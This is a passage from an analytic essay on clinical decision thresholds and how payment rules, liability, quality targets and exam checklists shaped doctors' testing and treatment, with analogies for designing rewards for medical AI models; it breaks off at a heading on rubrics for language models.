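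Researchers can infer a doctor's threshold from choices instead of asking for it. Ebell, Locatelli and Senn (2015), in *A novel approach to the determination of clinical decision thresholds*, showed 200 clinicians online vignettes with randomly varied probabilities of disease and asked whether they would rule the disease out, test or treat. For influenza, the testing threshold was 4.5% among American physicians and 32% among Swiss ones. For acute coronary syndrome, the Americans would accept the diagnosis without a test at a probability of 76%, and the Swiss at 58%. The researchers suspect that the gaps reflect differences between the two health systems, which would include how each pays doctors and how often patients sue.

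A later vignette study, *The impact of a rapid home test on telehealth decision-making for influenza* (2022), put the two thresholds for influenza at 23.7% and 62.8% before clinicians saw the result of a home test, and at 26.3% and 59.4% afterward. The thresholds were fairly stable within the study, as the theory requires, but far above the 4.5% that Ebell and colleagues found for Americans.

The treatment threshold also depends on the patient's condition. In a South African vignette study that de Rooij and colleagues describe, the threshold for treating tuberculosis in hospital patients with HIV was 3.4% if the patient was unstable and 79.6% if the patient was stable. A lower threshold makes sense for the unstable patient because waiting is much more dangerous. A reward with one cost ratio per disease would therefore be wrong for at least one of these patients.

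Other influences have less to do with the patient's interests. Winkler, Gerlach and colleagues (2023), in *Determinants of referral for suspected coronary artery disease*, interviewed nine German family doctors about 26 patients they had recently seen. They separated facts that changed the probability of heart disease from factors that changed the probability at which the doctor would refer, and found 11 of the second kind. One doctor had seen a nurse with back pain who was in fact having a heart attack and died. That doctor now sent patients to hospital on the slightest suspicion. Another had referred a woman of 82 who had bypass surgery, caught a serious infection and died six months later, and now preferred to wait. The same doctor admitted to writing most referrals for cardiac catheterization on Monday mornings, when the waiting room was full, and to being quicker to refer the local mayor.

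The nine doctors belonged to a university research network and were describing their own behavior, so their list of factors may be incomplete. It still shows a problem with using referral records as training data, because a model that learns to imitate them will also learn influences that shouldn't affect referrals, such as whether it is Monday morning. Some of the factors do belong in a reward. A long journey to the nearest cardiologist is a real drawback of deferring. Doctors also referred more readily when a patient rarely came to see them, and this may be evidence about the illness, since someone who seldom complains may have more reason to when he does.

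### When the outcome defines the disease

In some cases the doctors were right to ignore the calculated threshold because the calculation was wrong. Djulbegovic and colleagues illustrate their 2018 objection about double counting with a trial of the anticoagulant rivaroxaban. The patients had had a clot and finished 6 or 12 months of treatment. Of those who then took a placebo, 42 of 594 (7.1%) had another clot, compared with 8 of 602 (1.3%) on the drug, a relative reduction of 81.2%. The drug caused bleeding in a further 4.8%. Suppose for now that a bleed is as bad as a clot.

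A doctor might treat "another clot" as the disease and ask how probable it must be to justify the drug. She would calculate the benefit as 0.812 × 0.071, or 5.8%, and the threshold as 0.048/0.058, or 83%. In practice, no doctor waits for a probability that high. Her mistake is to use the 7.1% probability of another clot twice, once to reduce the benefit and again to compare with the threshold. If she instead treats the tendency to form clots as certain, the threshold is 0.048/0.812, or 5.9%. The average patient in the trial, at 7.1%, is above this corrected threshold and should therefore take the drug, despite being far below the faulty one.

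Most patients consider a bleed about three quarters as bad as a clot, which lowers the threshold to 4.4%. The threshold ranges from 0.3% to 5.9% across the values that patients have expressed. Djulbegovic and colleagues think these thresholds agree well with clinical guidelines. The match is loose, since the guidelines class a five-year risk of 3% as low, 15% as intermediate and 30% as high, whereas the trial's figures cover 6 to 12 months.

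The objection applies to many decisions, including those about preventing heart attacks and cancer relapses. But correcting the error never raises the threshold, so the objection can explain why doctors treat below the threshold given by a faulty calculation, but not why they treat tuberculosis only above the calculated threshold. A patient either has tuberculosis or doesn't at the time of the decision.

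The same mistake is easy to make in a reward specification. Suppose a model predicts the chance that a patient will have a heart attack this month, and the penalties are again 20 for a miss and 1 for a needless referral. The threshold for referral is then 4.8%. If the developer reasons that only one in ten people with heart disease will have an attack, and cuts the penalty for a miss to 2, she counts that uncertainty twice, because the model's prediction already includes it. The threshold rises to 33%.

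### Results that cannot change the decision

Baron, Beattie and Hershey (1988), in *Heuristics and biases in diagnostic reasoning*, asked people whether they would order a test that could not change the treatment. The patient had an 80% chance of globoma, an invented disease, and otherwise had popitis or flapemia. Each disease had a treatment that did not work for the other two. A scan would always be positive for popitis, always negative for flapemia, and equally likely to be positive or negative for globoma.

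If popitis and flapemia are equally likely, at 10% each, the probability of globoma after a positive scan is 0.4/(0.4 + 0.1), or 80%, the same as before the scan. A negative scan also leaves it at 80%. Even if popitis accounts for all of the remaining 20%, a positive scan lowers the probability of globoma only to 67%. The doctor should treat globoma whatever the scan shows, yet many participants wanted the scan even if it was expensive. The scan does show which of the two rarer diseases is still possible, and that seems to be enough to make it attractive.

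Useless information can also do harm once people have it. Bastardi and Shafir (1998), in *On the Pursuit and Misuse of Useless Information*, found that people often seek out a fact that would not have affected their choice if they had known it from the start. After seeking it out, they base their decision on it and make choices they would not otherwise have made.

Redelmeier, Shafir and Aujla (2001), in *The Beguiling Pursuit of More Information*, looked for the same effect in a survey of 1,206 dialysis nurses, urologists and academic physicians. In one scenario, described in a Princeton University article on Shafir's work, the nurses considered giving a kidney to a relative. Of those who knew from the start that they were a suitable donor, 44% were willing to donate, compared with 65% of those who first decided to be tested and then learned that they were suitable. Redelmeier and colleagues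 conclude that pursuing a fact makes it more prominent and leads clinicians to give it more weight.

This is a more serious problem for the theory than a preference for unnecessary scans. In the formula for sequential testing, the value of a decision depends only on what the doctor currently believes. Both groups of nurses had the same facts, so the order in which they got them should not have mattered.

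Clinicians who grade a model's questions may therefore give credit to questions that resolve a doubt without affecting the treatment. To guard against this, a developer can ask the graders to write down, before they see the reply, what they would do after each possible answer. A question gets no credit if they would do the same thing whatever the answer. The developer can also check whether the model has learned the nurses' inconsistency by giving it a fact at the outset in half of the cases and only on request in the rest, then comparing its decisions.

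### Whether the model was ever meant to describe doctors

Defenders of the threshold model can reply that Pauker and Kassirer worked out what a doctor should do, so evidence that doctors do something else doesn't refute the model, just as mistakes in sums don't refute arithmetic. This reply works well against the inflated probabilities, the globoma scan and the Monday referrals, because the doctors in those cases would probably accept the correction if someone pointed out the mistake.

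Few people can multiply 3.4578 by 4,678 in their heads, but they accept a calculator's answer. Djulbegovic and colleagues designed their 2014 experiment to find out whether doctors accept a calculated treatment threshold in the same way. Participants were told the threshold in the base cases, and 71% of them knew the principles of decision analysis, yet 14 of the 41 withheld treatment in the leukaemia base case. Either those 14 made an error that knowing the threshold didn't correct, or the calculation left out something they cared about. The formula doesn't show which explanation is right because it takes values as given, and a stronger aversion to causing harm produces a higher threshold.

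The reply does not solve the problem of double counting. A doctor who followed the 83% threshold perfectly would still have denied the drug to patients who needed it.

Dominitz and Manski (2026), in *Regret in Treatment Choice when Welfare Varies with an Uncertain Event*, raise a further difficulty for the norm. They use "regret" to mean the welfare lost by not knowing the true probabilities, not a feeling. They look for the combination of prediction model and threshold that keeps the largest possible regret small. The calculated threshold brings this regret to zero if the prediction model is correct and data are unlimited, but if the model is misspecified, that threshold can do badly and a different one can do better.

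A doctor's high threshold might therefore partly make up for her high estimates. If her estimates for tuberculosis are eight times too high and she treats at 20%, she is treating at a true probability of 2.5%, which is the calculated threshold. The Cleveland doctors, who named a 5% threshold but acted at 1.25%, would fit this pattern if they overestimated the risk of a clot fourfold, although they may not have followed their own rule. None of these studies measured doctors' estimates and thresholds on the same patients, so the idea remains a guess. It matters because a developer is likely to copy only the estimates or only the threshold. A well-calibrated model that used the first doctor's 20% threshold would leave untreated every patient whose probability of tuberculosis was between 2.5% and 20%, all of whom the doctor would have treated.

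## What payment, liability and quality targets did to testing

Like a reward specification, the rules doctors work under are written by other people and attach a gain or a loss to testing, waiting or treating. Insurers pay for some actions, courts punish others, and regulators publish figures on each hospital's performance. Several of these rules changed on a known date or covered only some patients, so researchers could measure their effects.

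### A deadline for antibiotics

In 2004, US hospitals began reporting how quickly they gave antibiotics to patients with pneumonia. *Reporting Hospitals' Antibiotic Timing in Pneumonia* (Friedberg, Mehrotra and Linder, 2009) describes a hospital's score as the percentage of adults discharged with a pneumonia diagnosis who had received their first dose within four hours of arrival.

The score excluded patients who turned out not to have pneumonia. A man with asthma who got antibiotics on arrival was not counted if a doctor corrected the diagnosis the next day. The hospital lost credit for late doses but not for unnecessary ones, so for scoring purposes the harm *H* in the treatment threshold was zero, which made the threshold zero too. The hospital also lost credit if a test delayed a pneumonia patient's antibiotics past four hours, however useful the test was.

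Suppose 100 people arrive with a cough and a fever, and 20 of them have pneumonia. Hospital A gives all 100 antibiotics at once. Hospital B first uses the pneumonia test from the earlier example, which detects 18 of the 20, and gets antibiotics to 15 of those in time. If B's doctors find the other two later, B scores 75% for timely treatment and A scores 100%. On the scale used before, A loses 800 points for its 80 needless courses. B loses 160 for its 16 false alarms, 100 for the tests and, if late antibiotics do no good, at most 450 for the five patients treated late. B gets the lower score even though it does at least 90 points less harm.

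Kanwar, Brar and colleagues (2007), in *Misdiagnosis of community-acquired pneumonia and inappropriate utilization of antibiotics*, compared patients admitted to a Detroit hospital with pneumonia in the first half of 2003, before guidelines recommended giving antibiotics within four hours, with those admitted in the first half of 2005. The share treated that quickly rose from 53.8% to 65.8%, but the share whose final diagnosis was still pneumonia fell from 75.9% to 58.9%. Mortality did not change significantly.

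The percentages imply that admissions for pneumonia rose from 199 to 319, and that about 37 of the additional 120 patients had the diagnosis confirmed. If the comparison is fair, the additional patients had roughly a 31% chance of pneumonia. By the earlier scores, that is above the 10% treatment threshold but inside the range (3.6–41.2%) where the doctor should test before treating. The estimate is rough, because respiratory infections vary from one winter to the next.

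Welker, Huston and McCue (2008), in *Antibiotic timing and errors in diagnosing pneumonia*, studied 548 patients from before and after the time limit for giving antibiotics dropped from eight hours to four. According to a news report by O'Reilly (2008), the share who met the criteria for pneumonia at admission fell from 45.9% to 33.8%. The *odds* of meeting the criteria fell by 39%, which O'Reilly misreports as doctors becoming 39% more likely to misdiagnose pneumonia. The share of patients who did not meet the criteria rose by about 22%, from 54.1% to 66.2%. The average wait for antibiotics was already well under four hours and hardly changed, going from 167 minutes under the eight-hour limit to 158 under the four-hour one.

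Both studies included only patients already diagnosed with pneumonia. Friedberg and colleagues used a national sample of 13,042 emergency visits by adults with respiratory symptoms from 2001 to 2005. Doctors diagnosed pneumonia in 10% of these visits before public reporting and 11% afterward, and gave antibiotics in 34% before and 35% afterward. Neither difference was statistically significant. High-scoring hospitals differed mainly in seeing all their patients sooner, after an average of 38 minutes compared with 66 at the lowest-scoring hospitals.

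This is good evidence that the Detroit pattern was not the national one, since the survey would probably have shown a 60% rise in pneumonia diagnoses. The survey didn't record whether diagnoses were right, so accuracy could still have fallen. But because the rate of diagnosis held steady, any increase in false diagnoses would have to be matched by a similar increase in missed cases. Money may explain part of the difference. Kanwar and colleagues note that insurers had tied payments to the four-hour limit, and Friedberg and colleagues cite a study of a pay-for-performance program in which high-scoring hospitals gave more antibiotics to patients with heart failure, asthma and chronic lung disease. Friedberg and colleagues could not tell which hospitals in their own sample had financial incentives.

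Wachter and colleagues (2008), in *Public Reporting of Antibiotic Timing in Patients with Pneumonia*, drew five lessons from the episode. The first is that results from patients with a known diagnosis should be applied cautiously, if at all, to patients who don't have one yet. Faster antibiotics may well help people who have pneumonia, but a doctor in an emergency department doesn't yet know which patients have it. A developer makes the same mistake by testing a model's treatment advice only on confirmed cases, because a model that recommends antibiotics to everyone would get full marks. Wachter and colleagues also suggested scoring some measures in bands instead of all or nothing, involving the people who would have to use the measures, reassessing measures regularly, and limiting financial and intellectual bias among their designers.

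The National Quality Forum, which endorses such measures, replaced the four-hour limit with a six-hour one in April 2007 because of unintended consequences. Medicare, the public insurer for older Americans, had tied hospital payments to reporting the measure and had to issue a new rule before it could switch. It therefore kept the four-hour version until January 2009, according to *Change in Composition of the National Inpatient Hospital Quality Pneumonia Measure Set* (Poyer, 2008).

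Diagnostic accuracy at the Detroit hospital did not return to its 2003 level under the longer limit. Daas, Sanchez and colleagues (2012), in *Time to Antibiotics for Community-Acquired Pneumonia*, found that the final diagnosis matched the admitting one in 75.5% of patients in 2003, 60.1% in 2005 and 64.3% in 2008, when the six-hour limit applied. The longer limit was easier to meet, but there was still no penalty for treating patients who did not have pneumonia. In 2011 CMS, the agency that runs Medicare, proposed dropping the six-hour limit as well because it could lead to inappropriate antibiotic use, and Quality Reporting Center's *IQR Program Rule History* lists its removal in the rule for 2012. In an essay on The Health Care Blog, Wachter described the consequences as "antibiotics at triage for everyone with a cough" and praised Medicare for responding to the evidence.

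Hospitals continued to misdiagnose pneumonia after the measure ended. *Inappropriate Diagnosis of Pneumonia Among Hospitalized Adults*, a study of 17,290 patients treated for pneumonia in 48 Michigan hospitals, found that 12.0% had been inappropriately diagnosed. The risk was highest for older patients and those with dementia or confusion.

Medicare has since adopted a similar deadline for sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. Its 2015 measure, SEP-1, requires broad-spectrum antibiotics within three hours, along with blood cultures and other steps. A hospital gets credit only if clinicians perform every step, as the physician Chanu Rhee explains in Healio's *Changes to SEP-1 sepsis management bundle spark concern among experts* (2023). At that time, CMS planned to tie payments to compliance from fiscal year 2026.

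In *New Recommendations to Improve Sepsis Outcomes*, SHEA, a society of hospital infection specialists, objects that many serious conditions look like sepsis at first and that the measure pushes clinicians to treat them all as sepsis. A review of 17 observational studies, described in CIDRAP's *Study finds no link between CMS sepsis bundle, fewer deaths*, found no good evidence that compliance reduces deaths. It did find signs of a benefit in some groups, including patients with septic shock, the most severe form. A deadline makes most sense for patients with septic shock, since delay harms them most and their diagnosis is less doubtful.

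### A penalty for missing something

Malpractice law mainly encourages doctors to order more tests. A patient can sue over a missed cancer but seldom over an unnecessary scan, and the insurer usually pays for the scan. Ordering tests to protect against lawsuits is called *defensive medicine*.

The threshold formulas predict that a heavier penalty for missed disease shifts testing toward patients at lower risk. Suppose fear of a lawsuit makes a doctor count a missed pneumonia as twice as bad, so that *B* rises from 90 to 180 and everything else stays the same. The range of probabilities in which she tests moves from 3.6–41.2% to 1.8–26.9%. She starts testing patients with a 2% or 3% chance of pneumonia, whom she used to send home, but gives antibiotics without a test to patients with a 30% or 40% chance, whom she used to test. The penalty therefore increases testing only if most patients are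 at low risk, as they are in general practice.

The effect of liability is hard to measure because almost every patient can sue. *Defensive Medicine* (Frakes and Gruber, 2019) studies an exception in the US military. Active-duty service members cannot sue over negligent care in a military hospital, but their family members can, and so can anyone treated in a civilian hospital. When a base hospital closed, its patients often moved to civilian hospitals, where service members could sue. This let Frakes and Gruber compare the change in care for service members with the change for families, which removes the effect of hospital differences that apply equally to both groups.

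Frakes and Gruber found what they call suggestive evidence that spending on hospital stays was about 5% lower when patients could not sue, with no measurable harm to their health. Much of the difference seems to come from fewer diagnostic tests, according to the interview *Defensive Medicine is Real and Raises Health Care Costs*. If so, many of the extra tests done when patients could sue were probably for patients below the testing threshold, although this kind of study might not detect a small number of missed diagnoses.

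Another study found that reducing doctors' liability had almost no effect. Texas in 2003, and Georgia and South Carolina in 2005, made emergency doctors liable only for gross negligence, which is much harder to prove than ordinary negligence. *The Effect of Malpractice Reform on Emergency Department Care* (Waxman, Greenberg and colleagues, 2014) examined CT and MRI use, hospital admissions and the average charge per visit in each state. Eight of the nine comparisons showed no reduction due to the reform. The exception was Georgia, where charges fell by 3.6% (95% confidence interval 0.9–6.2%).

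The two findings are compatible. Military doctors were completely immune from lawsuits by some patients, while emergency doctors in the three states could still be sued and may not have felt much safer. Waxman offers another explanation in RAND's *Making It More Difficult to Sue Physicians for Malpractice May Not Reduce 'Defensive Medicine'* (2014). Ordering the scan may remain the easiest choice even when the legal risk falls. Lowering the penalty for a miss does little to reduce testing when a doctor can order a scan in a few seconds and someone else pays for it.

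Liability can also discourage intervention. MD+DI's *What If We Couldn't Sue Our Doctors for Malpractice?* describes a separate study of military births, in which Frakes and Gruber found that doctors performed about 4% more caesarean sections when they were immune from lawsuits. An operation that goes wrong is an obvious ground for a lawsuit, so immunity seems to have made doctors more willing to operate. The effect of adding a safety penalty to a model's reward should likewise depend on which errors graders notice. If they notice missed emergencies but not needless referrals, the model will learn to refer more, and if they notice only the harm its recommendations cause, it will learn to recommend less.

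### A payment for each test

Under *fee-for-service* payment, doctors and clinics earn money for every test they perform. In the pneumonia example, a bonus larger than the cost of a test made it profitable to test everyone, even when the result would change nothing. Doctors have motives besides income, so we need data to estimate the size of the effect.

*Do Physicians' Financial Incentives Affect Medical Treatment and Patient Health?* (Clemens and Gottlieb, 2014) studies what happened after Medicare merged many of the regions it used to adjust fees for local costs in 1997. Fees rose in some places and fell in others for reasons unrelated to how sick the patients were or how local doctors practiced. On average, a 2% increase in fees led to a 3% increase in the amount of care. Elective procedures such as cataract surgery responded much more than procedures that leave the doctor less choice.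 Doctors who were not radiologists also provided more MRI scans where fees had risen, which suggests that higher fees led some of them to invest in scanners. The effects on patients' health were small, though the estimates were imprecise.

The incentive is stronger when the doctor who orders a scan also profits from it, which is called *self-referral*. In *Higher Use of Advanced Imaging Services by Providers Who Self-Refer Costing Medicare Millions*, the US Government Accountability Office (2012) followed doctors and other providers who began to self-refer in 2009. Their average number of MRI referrals rose 67%, from 25.1 in 2008 to 42.0 in 2010. Over the same period, referrals fell slightly among providers who had always self-referred and among those who never did.

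That comparison is less convincing than the change in fees, because a doctor who expects to order more scans has more reason to buy a scanner. But part of the 67% is probably due to the payment, since the fee study found an effect in the same direction and doesn't have this weakness.

Neither study found that doctors tested everyone. Doctors have limited time, colleagues who may object and some concern for patients who don't need a scan. A model in training has such restraints only if they come from its earlier training or the reward, so a bonus for asking questions could distort its behavior more than a fee distorts a doctor's.

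### What the price of a test leaves out

The price of a test is often a small part of its total cost. An abnormal result leads to more tests, appointments and sometimes treatment, even if the first test was unnecessary. Ganguli, Lupo and colleagues (2019) call this a *cascade*. In *Prevalence and Cost of Care Cascades After Low-Value Preoperative Electrocardiogram for Cataract Surgery*, they studied heart tracings ordered before cataract surgery, which is so safe that guidelines advise against routine preoperative testing. Of 110,183 Medicare patients, 12,408 had the tracing. Those patients had between 5 and 11 more events per 100 people than the others, such as further heart tests and visits to specialists. Medicare paid about $3.3 million a year for the tracings and up to $35 million for the care that followed.

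A cascade can also start from an *incidental finding*, something the doctor wasn't looking for, such as a spot on the lung in a scan of the spine. *Cascades of Care After Incidental Findings in a US National Survey of Physicians* (2019), by Ganguli and colleagues, surveyed 376 American doctors about such cascades. Of these, 94% had seen a cascade that led to nothing important, and 68% said that cascades had caused their patients psychological harm. But 91% had also seen one that uncovered an important problem they could treat. Any penalty for ordering a test should therefore count the expense and harm of follow-up minus its benefits.

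Suppose that this net cost adds 3 points to the pneumonia test, raising *k* from 1 to 4. The thresholds become

$$p_{\text{test}} = \frac{2+4}{2+81} \approx 7.2\%, \qquad p_{\text{treat}} = \frac{8-4}{8+9} \approx 23.5\%$$

The range in which testing is worthwhile shrinks from 3.6–41.2% to 7.2–23.5%, less than half its former width.

| Probability of pneumonia | Value of the test before its cost | Value after its cost, *k* = 1 | Value after its cost, *k* = 4 | Best plan, *k* = 4 |
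|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 2.15 | 1.15 | −1.85 | Do nothing |
| 10% | 6.3 | 5.3 | 2.3 | Test |
| 20% | 4.6 | 3.6 | 0.6 | Test |
| 30% | 2.9 | 1.9 | −1.1 | Treat |

The calculation deducts the same 3 points for every patient. If instead only false alarms led to follow-up, at 15 points each, healthy patients would still lose 3 points on average, but patients with pneumonia would lose nothing. The range would then be 7.0–28.6%. The lower threshold would hardly change, because nearly everyone tested at that threshold is healthy.

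A developer who bases the penalty for ordering a test on a hospital's fee schedule will therefore set it too low, and a model trained with that penalty will order too many tests for people who are probably well. The error is smaller for a question in a conversation, which takes a few seconds, but questions can start cascades too. If a chatbot asks a healthy person about twenty symptoms, he will probably have one or two of them, and the chatbot may then send him for tests.

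Trials have not shown that testing reassures patients who are unlikely to have a serious disease, although doctors sometimes defend such tests on that ground. *Reassurance After Diagnostic Testing With a Low Pretest Probability of Serious Disease* (Rolfe and Burton, 2013) combined 14 randomized trials with 3,828 patients, who had complaints such as indigestion, back pain or headache. It found no overall effect of testing on how much patients worried about illness (odds ratio 0.87, 95% confidence interval 0.55–1.39) or on whether their symptoms persisted (0.99, 0.85–1.15). Only three trials measured worry about illness, so a modest effect in either direction remains possible.

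The tested patients did make slightly fewer return visits to their doctors, with an odds ratio of 0.77 after Rolfe and Burton excluded the trials with outlying results, but an expensive scan is a poor way to achieve such a small reduction. Patients may still ask for tests and feel better looked after when they get them. A reward based on users' ratings could therefore teach a model to recommend tests that don't leave people any less worried.

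### Missed diagnoses

Doctors miss many serious illnesses, even though they also order too many tests. Newman-Toker, Nassery and colleagues (2023), in *Burden of serious harms from diagnostic error in the USA*, estimated that 795,000 Americans a year die or are permanently disabled because someone misdiagnosed a dangerous disease. For a set of diseases, they multiplied the number of new cases of each by the share that doctors miss and by the share of missed cases that end in serious harm, then extrapolated to the remaining dangerous diseases. The plausible range is wide, from 598,000 to 1,023,000, because the error rates come from many separate studies of varying quality.

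Too little testing accounts for only some of these cases. In others, the doctor ordered the right test but misread the result or never received it. *Diagnostic Errors in Hospitalized Adults Who Died or Were Transferred to the Intensive Care Unit* (Auerbach, Lee and colleagues, 2024) reviewed the records of 2,428 such patients at 29 American hospitals and found a missed or delayed diagnosis in 23%. It estimated that eliminating problems with choosing and interpreting tests would prevent about a fifth of these errors. The patients were unusually ill, so the 23% doesn't apply to hospital patients in general.

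The same doctors can test low-risk patients too often and high-risk patients too rarely. In *Diagnosing Physician Error*, Mullainathan and Obermeyer (2022) trained an algorithm to predict which emergency patients would test positive for a blocked heart artery. Doctors tested many patients with low predicted risk, who gained little from it. They also left many high-risk patients untested, some of whom later had heart attacks or died. To check that the doctors weren't acting on information missing from the algorithm's data, Mullainathan and Obermeyer compared shifts when doctors happened to test more with shifts when they tested less. High-risk patients who arrived during the shifts with more testing did better afterward, but low-risk patients did not.

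Changing the price of a test can't correct both errors, because the doctor still decides based on her own estimate of the risk. Suppose she thinks one patient has a 5% chance of pneumonia when it is really 1%, and another has a 2% chance when it is really 15%. With *k* = 1, she tests the first patient and sends the second home. Raising *k* to 4 spares the first patient an unnecessary test but doesn't help the second. Making the test free doesn't help him either, because 2% is still below the testing threshold of 2.4%. If she had known his real probability, she would have tested him at either price.

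## Scoring inquiry by checklist in medical exams and AI rubrics

An examiner can list the questions and tests that suit a particular case and give points for each, instead of setting the same penalty for a test for every patient. Examiners in medicine started doing this in the 1960s, and AI developers now grade language models in much the same way.

### Points for every choice

The examiners used *patient management problems*, which *Assessment in the context of problem-based learning* (van der Vleuten and Schuwirth, 2019) describes as paper simulations. The candidate read a patient's first complaint and chose what to ask, examine and order, and examiners scored every choice. Many versions printed the findings in invisible ink, so a candidate who wanted a chest X-ray rubbed that line with a special pen to reveal the result. A single problem could take 90 minutes, according to *A practical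 guide to assessing clinical decision-making skills using the key features approach* (Farmer and Page, 2005).

Norcini, Swanson and colleagues (1985), in *Reliability, validity and efficiency of multiple choice question and patient management problem item formats*, set out the scoring for the American certifying exam in internal medicine, which 7,000–8,000 candidates took each year. For each case, a committee sorted 30 to 60 options into six categories, typically with these points:

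| Category of option | Points |
|---|---|
| Indicated and essential | +10 |
| Indicated but not essential | +5 |
| Neither indicated nor contraindicated | 0 |
| Not indicated but harmless | −2 |
| Not indicated, and expensive or somewhat dangerous | −6 |
| Not indicated and dangerous | −12 |

The candidate's raw score was the sum of the points for the chosen options. Suppose a case has 6 essential options, 10 useful ones, 8 neutral ones and 10 that are pointless but harmless. An expert picks the 6 essential options and 2 useful ones, which settle the case, and scores 70 with 8 choices. A thorough beginner picks every essential, useful and neutral option and 5 of the pointless ones, and scores 60 + 50 − 10 = 100 with 29 choices.

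The scoring also encouraged candidates to choose an option when in doubt. A useful option gained 5 points and a pointless one lost 2, so by the treatment threshold formula, a candidate should choose any option with more than a 2/(2 + 5), or 29%, chance of being useful.

A more basic flaw is that each option had a fixed number of points, although the value of information depends on what the doctor already knows. If two tests answer the same question, either may be appropriate, but the second adds little once she has the result of the first. A candidate who ordered both still got the points for both.

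Farmer and Page report that the scoring often rewarded thorough data gathering more than good decisions. They also report that the expected difference between junior and experienced doctors did not appear, which is a weaker finding than beginners beating experts. Norcini and colleagues found that the problems separated strong candidates from weak ones about as well as most multiple-choice questions did. But their candidates were taking the exam for the first time after specialist training, so the result is little evidence about experienced doctors who have learned which questions to skip. The exam also usually supplied the history and physical findings at the start, which left candidates less room to ask needless questions.

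### Why examiners gave the format up

Besides the complaint about thoroughness, there was a complaint that candidates' scores were inconsistent across cases. Van der Vleuten and Schuwirth report that a candidate's scores on different cases correlated at only 0.1–0.2, so performance on one case explained 1–4% of the variation in performance on another. An exam therefore needs many cases, but long cases leave time for only a few.

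Norcini and colleagues measured the effect on *reliability*, the consistency with which a test ranks candidates, where 1 is perfect. In four hours of testing, patient management problems would reach 0.63–0.70 and multiple-choice questions 0.85–0.88. Once corrected for this unreliability, scores on the two formats correlated at 0.86–0.93, so they were mostly measuring the same thing. The researchers also compared exam scores with ratings from training program directors and with whether candidates belonged to a strong or weak group. Patient management problems alone accounted for 1–13% of the variation in these measures that the exam could explain.

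According to van der Vleuten and Schuwirth, experts also disagreed about the best route through a problem and how much credit each decision deserved. A candidate could therefore lose points for taking a route that some experts would have preferred.

Georges Bordage and Gordon Page proposed testing only the *key features* of a case, the few steps that decide whether the doctor resolves it. In 1992, the Medical Council of Canada replaced the patient management problems in its licensing exam with this format. Its *Guidelines for the Development of Key Feature Problems & Test Cases* (2012) give the example of a 56-year-old man with a painful, swollen calf. The candidate first lists up to two diagnoses and gets the point if one is deep vein thrombosis, a clot in the leg. Listing three diagnoses scores zero.

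The candidate then chooses up to seven items to ask about from a list of 26, or an option saying that no other information is needed. To earn the point, the candidate must choose at least five of six risk factors for a clot, including smoking, recent surgery and a recent intercontinental flight. Anyone who chooses more than seven items gets zero, as would the beginner in the earlier example who chose 29 options.

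Some limits are hidden from candidates. In another case, a woman who is 31 weeks pregnant has been bleeding, and candidates may select "as many as are appropriate" of 16 actions. Anyone who selects more than six scores zero on every key feature that the question tests. A cap like this is a crude penalty because it deducts nothing for the first six actions and removes all the question's marks at the seventh. It can work in an exam because the committee knows roughly how many actions the case requires, but a chatbot would need a different cap for each patient.

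The Council's penalties for dangerous choices depend partly on whether somebody else would catch the mistake. A pelvic examination could cause fatal bleeding in this patient, so choosing it scores zero on the relevant feature. Ordering an unnecessary angiogram need not score zero, because a radiologist or cardiologist would probably cancel it. But there may be nobody to stop a doctor who sends a patient home in the middle of the night. The same distinction would be useful in a reward for a model, because a clinician may review its orders in one hospital, while in another they may go straight to the patient.

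Writing such keys by hand can introduce errors. The Council prints the bleeding case twice, and in one version the entry meant to penalize ordering a fetal monitor has the number of a blood-clotting test instead. A computer using that key would give a candidate zero for ordering the clotting test, which is a reasonable choice.

The Council reports a reliability of about 0.70 for 32 cases in three and a half hours and calls this a huge increase over the old format. The gain looks modest compared with the American exam. A four-hour version would reach about 0.73, compared with 0.63–0.70 for the American exam's patient management problems, although the two exams had different candidates. The clearer benefit is that the new scoring no longer rewards thoroughness.

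Van der Vleuten and Schuwirth think that key-feature questions mainly test the decision at the end of clinical reasoning, and that examiners still lack a good test of the reasoning itself. An American project tried to assess more of the reasoning process. In field tests in 1989 and 1990, candidates typed orders for a simulated patient, and a computer matched them to 3,000 recognized actions. According to *Scoring Computerized Patient Simulations*, the scoring gave partial credit for timeliness and sequence as well as appropriateness. Scoring the sequence partly accounts for the fact that a test can be valuable early in a case and useless later.

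### Willingness to guess

In the American exam, candidates could lose 12 points for a dangerous choice in a patient management problem but none for a wrong answer to a multiple-choice question. Other medical exams take points off for wrong answers and let candidates choose "don't know". Maastricht University in the Netherlands long did this in its progress test, which medical students sit repeatedly during their studies.

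Suppose each question has five options, a right answer earns 1 point, a wrong one loses a quarter of a point and "don't know" scores 0. The error-penalty formula puts the threshold for answering at 20%, the chance that a blind guess is right. Two students can each rule out two options on 30 questions but don't know which of the remaining three is right. One chooses "don't know" every time. The other guesses and expects to gain 1/3 − (2/3 × 1/4), or one sixth of a point, per question. The guesser finishes 5 points ahead on average, although both know the same amount.

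With a penalty of 1, the bold student would instead expect to finish 10 points behind. Either way, the score depends on willingness to guess as well as knowledge. This gives examiners who want to measure only knowledge a good reason to drop the "don't know" option, but medical chatbots also need to detect when a guess is too risky, so their evaluators have a good reason to keep it.

### Checklists and experienced doctors

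Examiners also use checklists when candidates interview actors who play patients. The examiner ticks off each listed question the candidate asks and may also give a *global rating*, an overall judgement of the performance. *OSCE checklists do not capture increasing levels of expertise* (Hodges, Regehr and colleagues, 1999) compared these two scores for 14 medical students on clinical placements, 14 trainee family doctors and 14 experienced family doctors. Each participant interviewed two actors, for 15 minutes each. The experienced doctors got the best global ratings and the worst checklist scores.

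This study shows the reversal that is missing from the evidence on patient management problems. But it was small, with 42 people and two interviews, and the three groups did not differ significantly in how accurately they diagnosed the patients. The experienced doctors may have reached the same answers with fewer questions, or the examiners may have preferred their manner.

Checklists have done better in more recent research. At most of the stations where researchers compared the two measures, internal medicine residents' checklist scores rose with years of training about as much as their ratings did. That doesn't contradict Hodges and colleagues, because doctors with long experience have learned to leave out some questions, while doctors in their first four years of specialist training may still be learning which ones to ask.

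The choice of checklist items also matters. Yudkowsky, Park and colleagues (2014), in *Clinically Discriminating Checklists Versus Thoroughness Checklists*, gave six cases to 155 final-year medical students in Chicago. Faculty wrote checklists of about 20 items per case, and four clinicians marked the items that helped distinguish between the competing diagnoses. Scores based only on those items were more internally consistent (0.92 instead of 0.80), and the actors recorded those items more accurately. The measure of how well scores would generalize rose only from 0.504 to 0.533. The shorter list was therefore a better instrument, but the study did not compare students with experienced doctors, so it can't show that a shorter list removes the reversal.

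### Rubrics for language models

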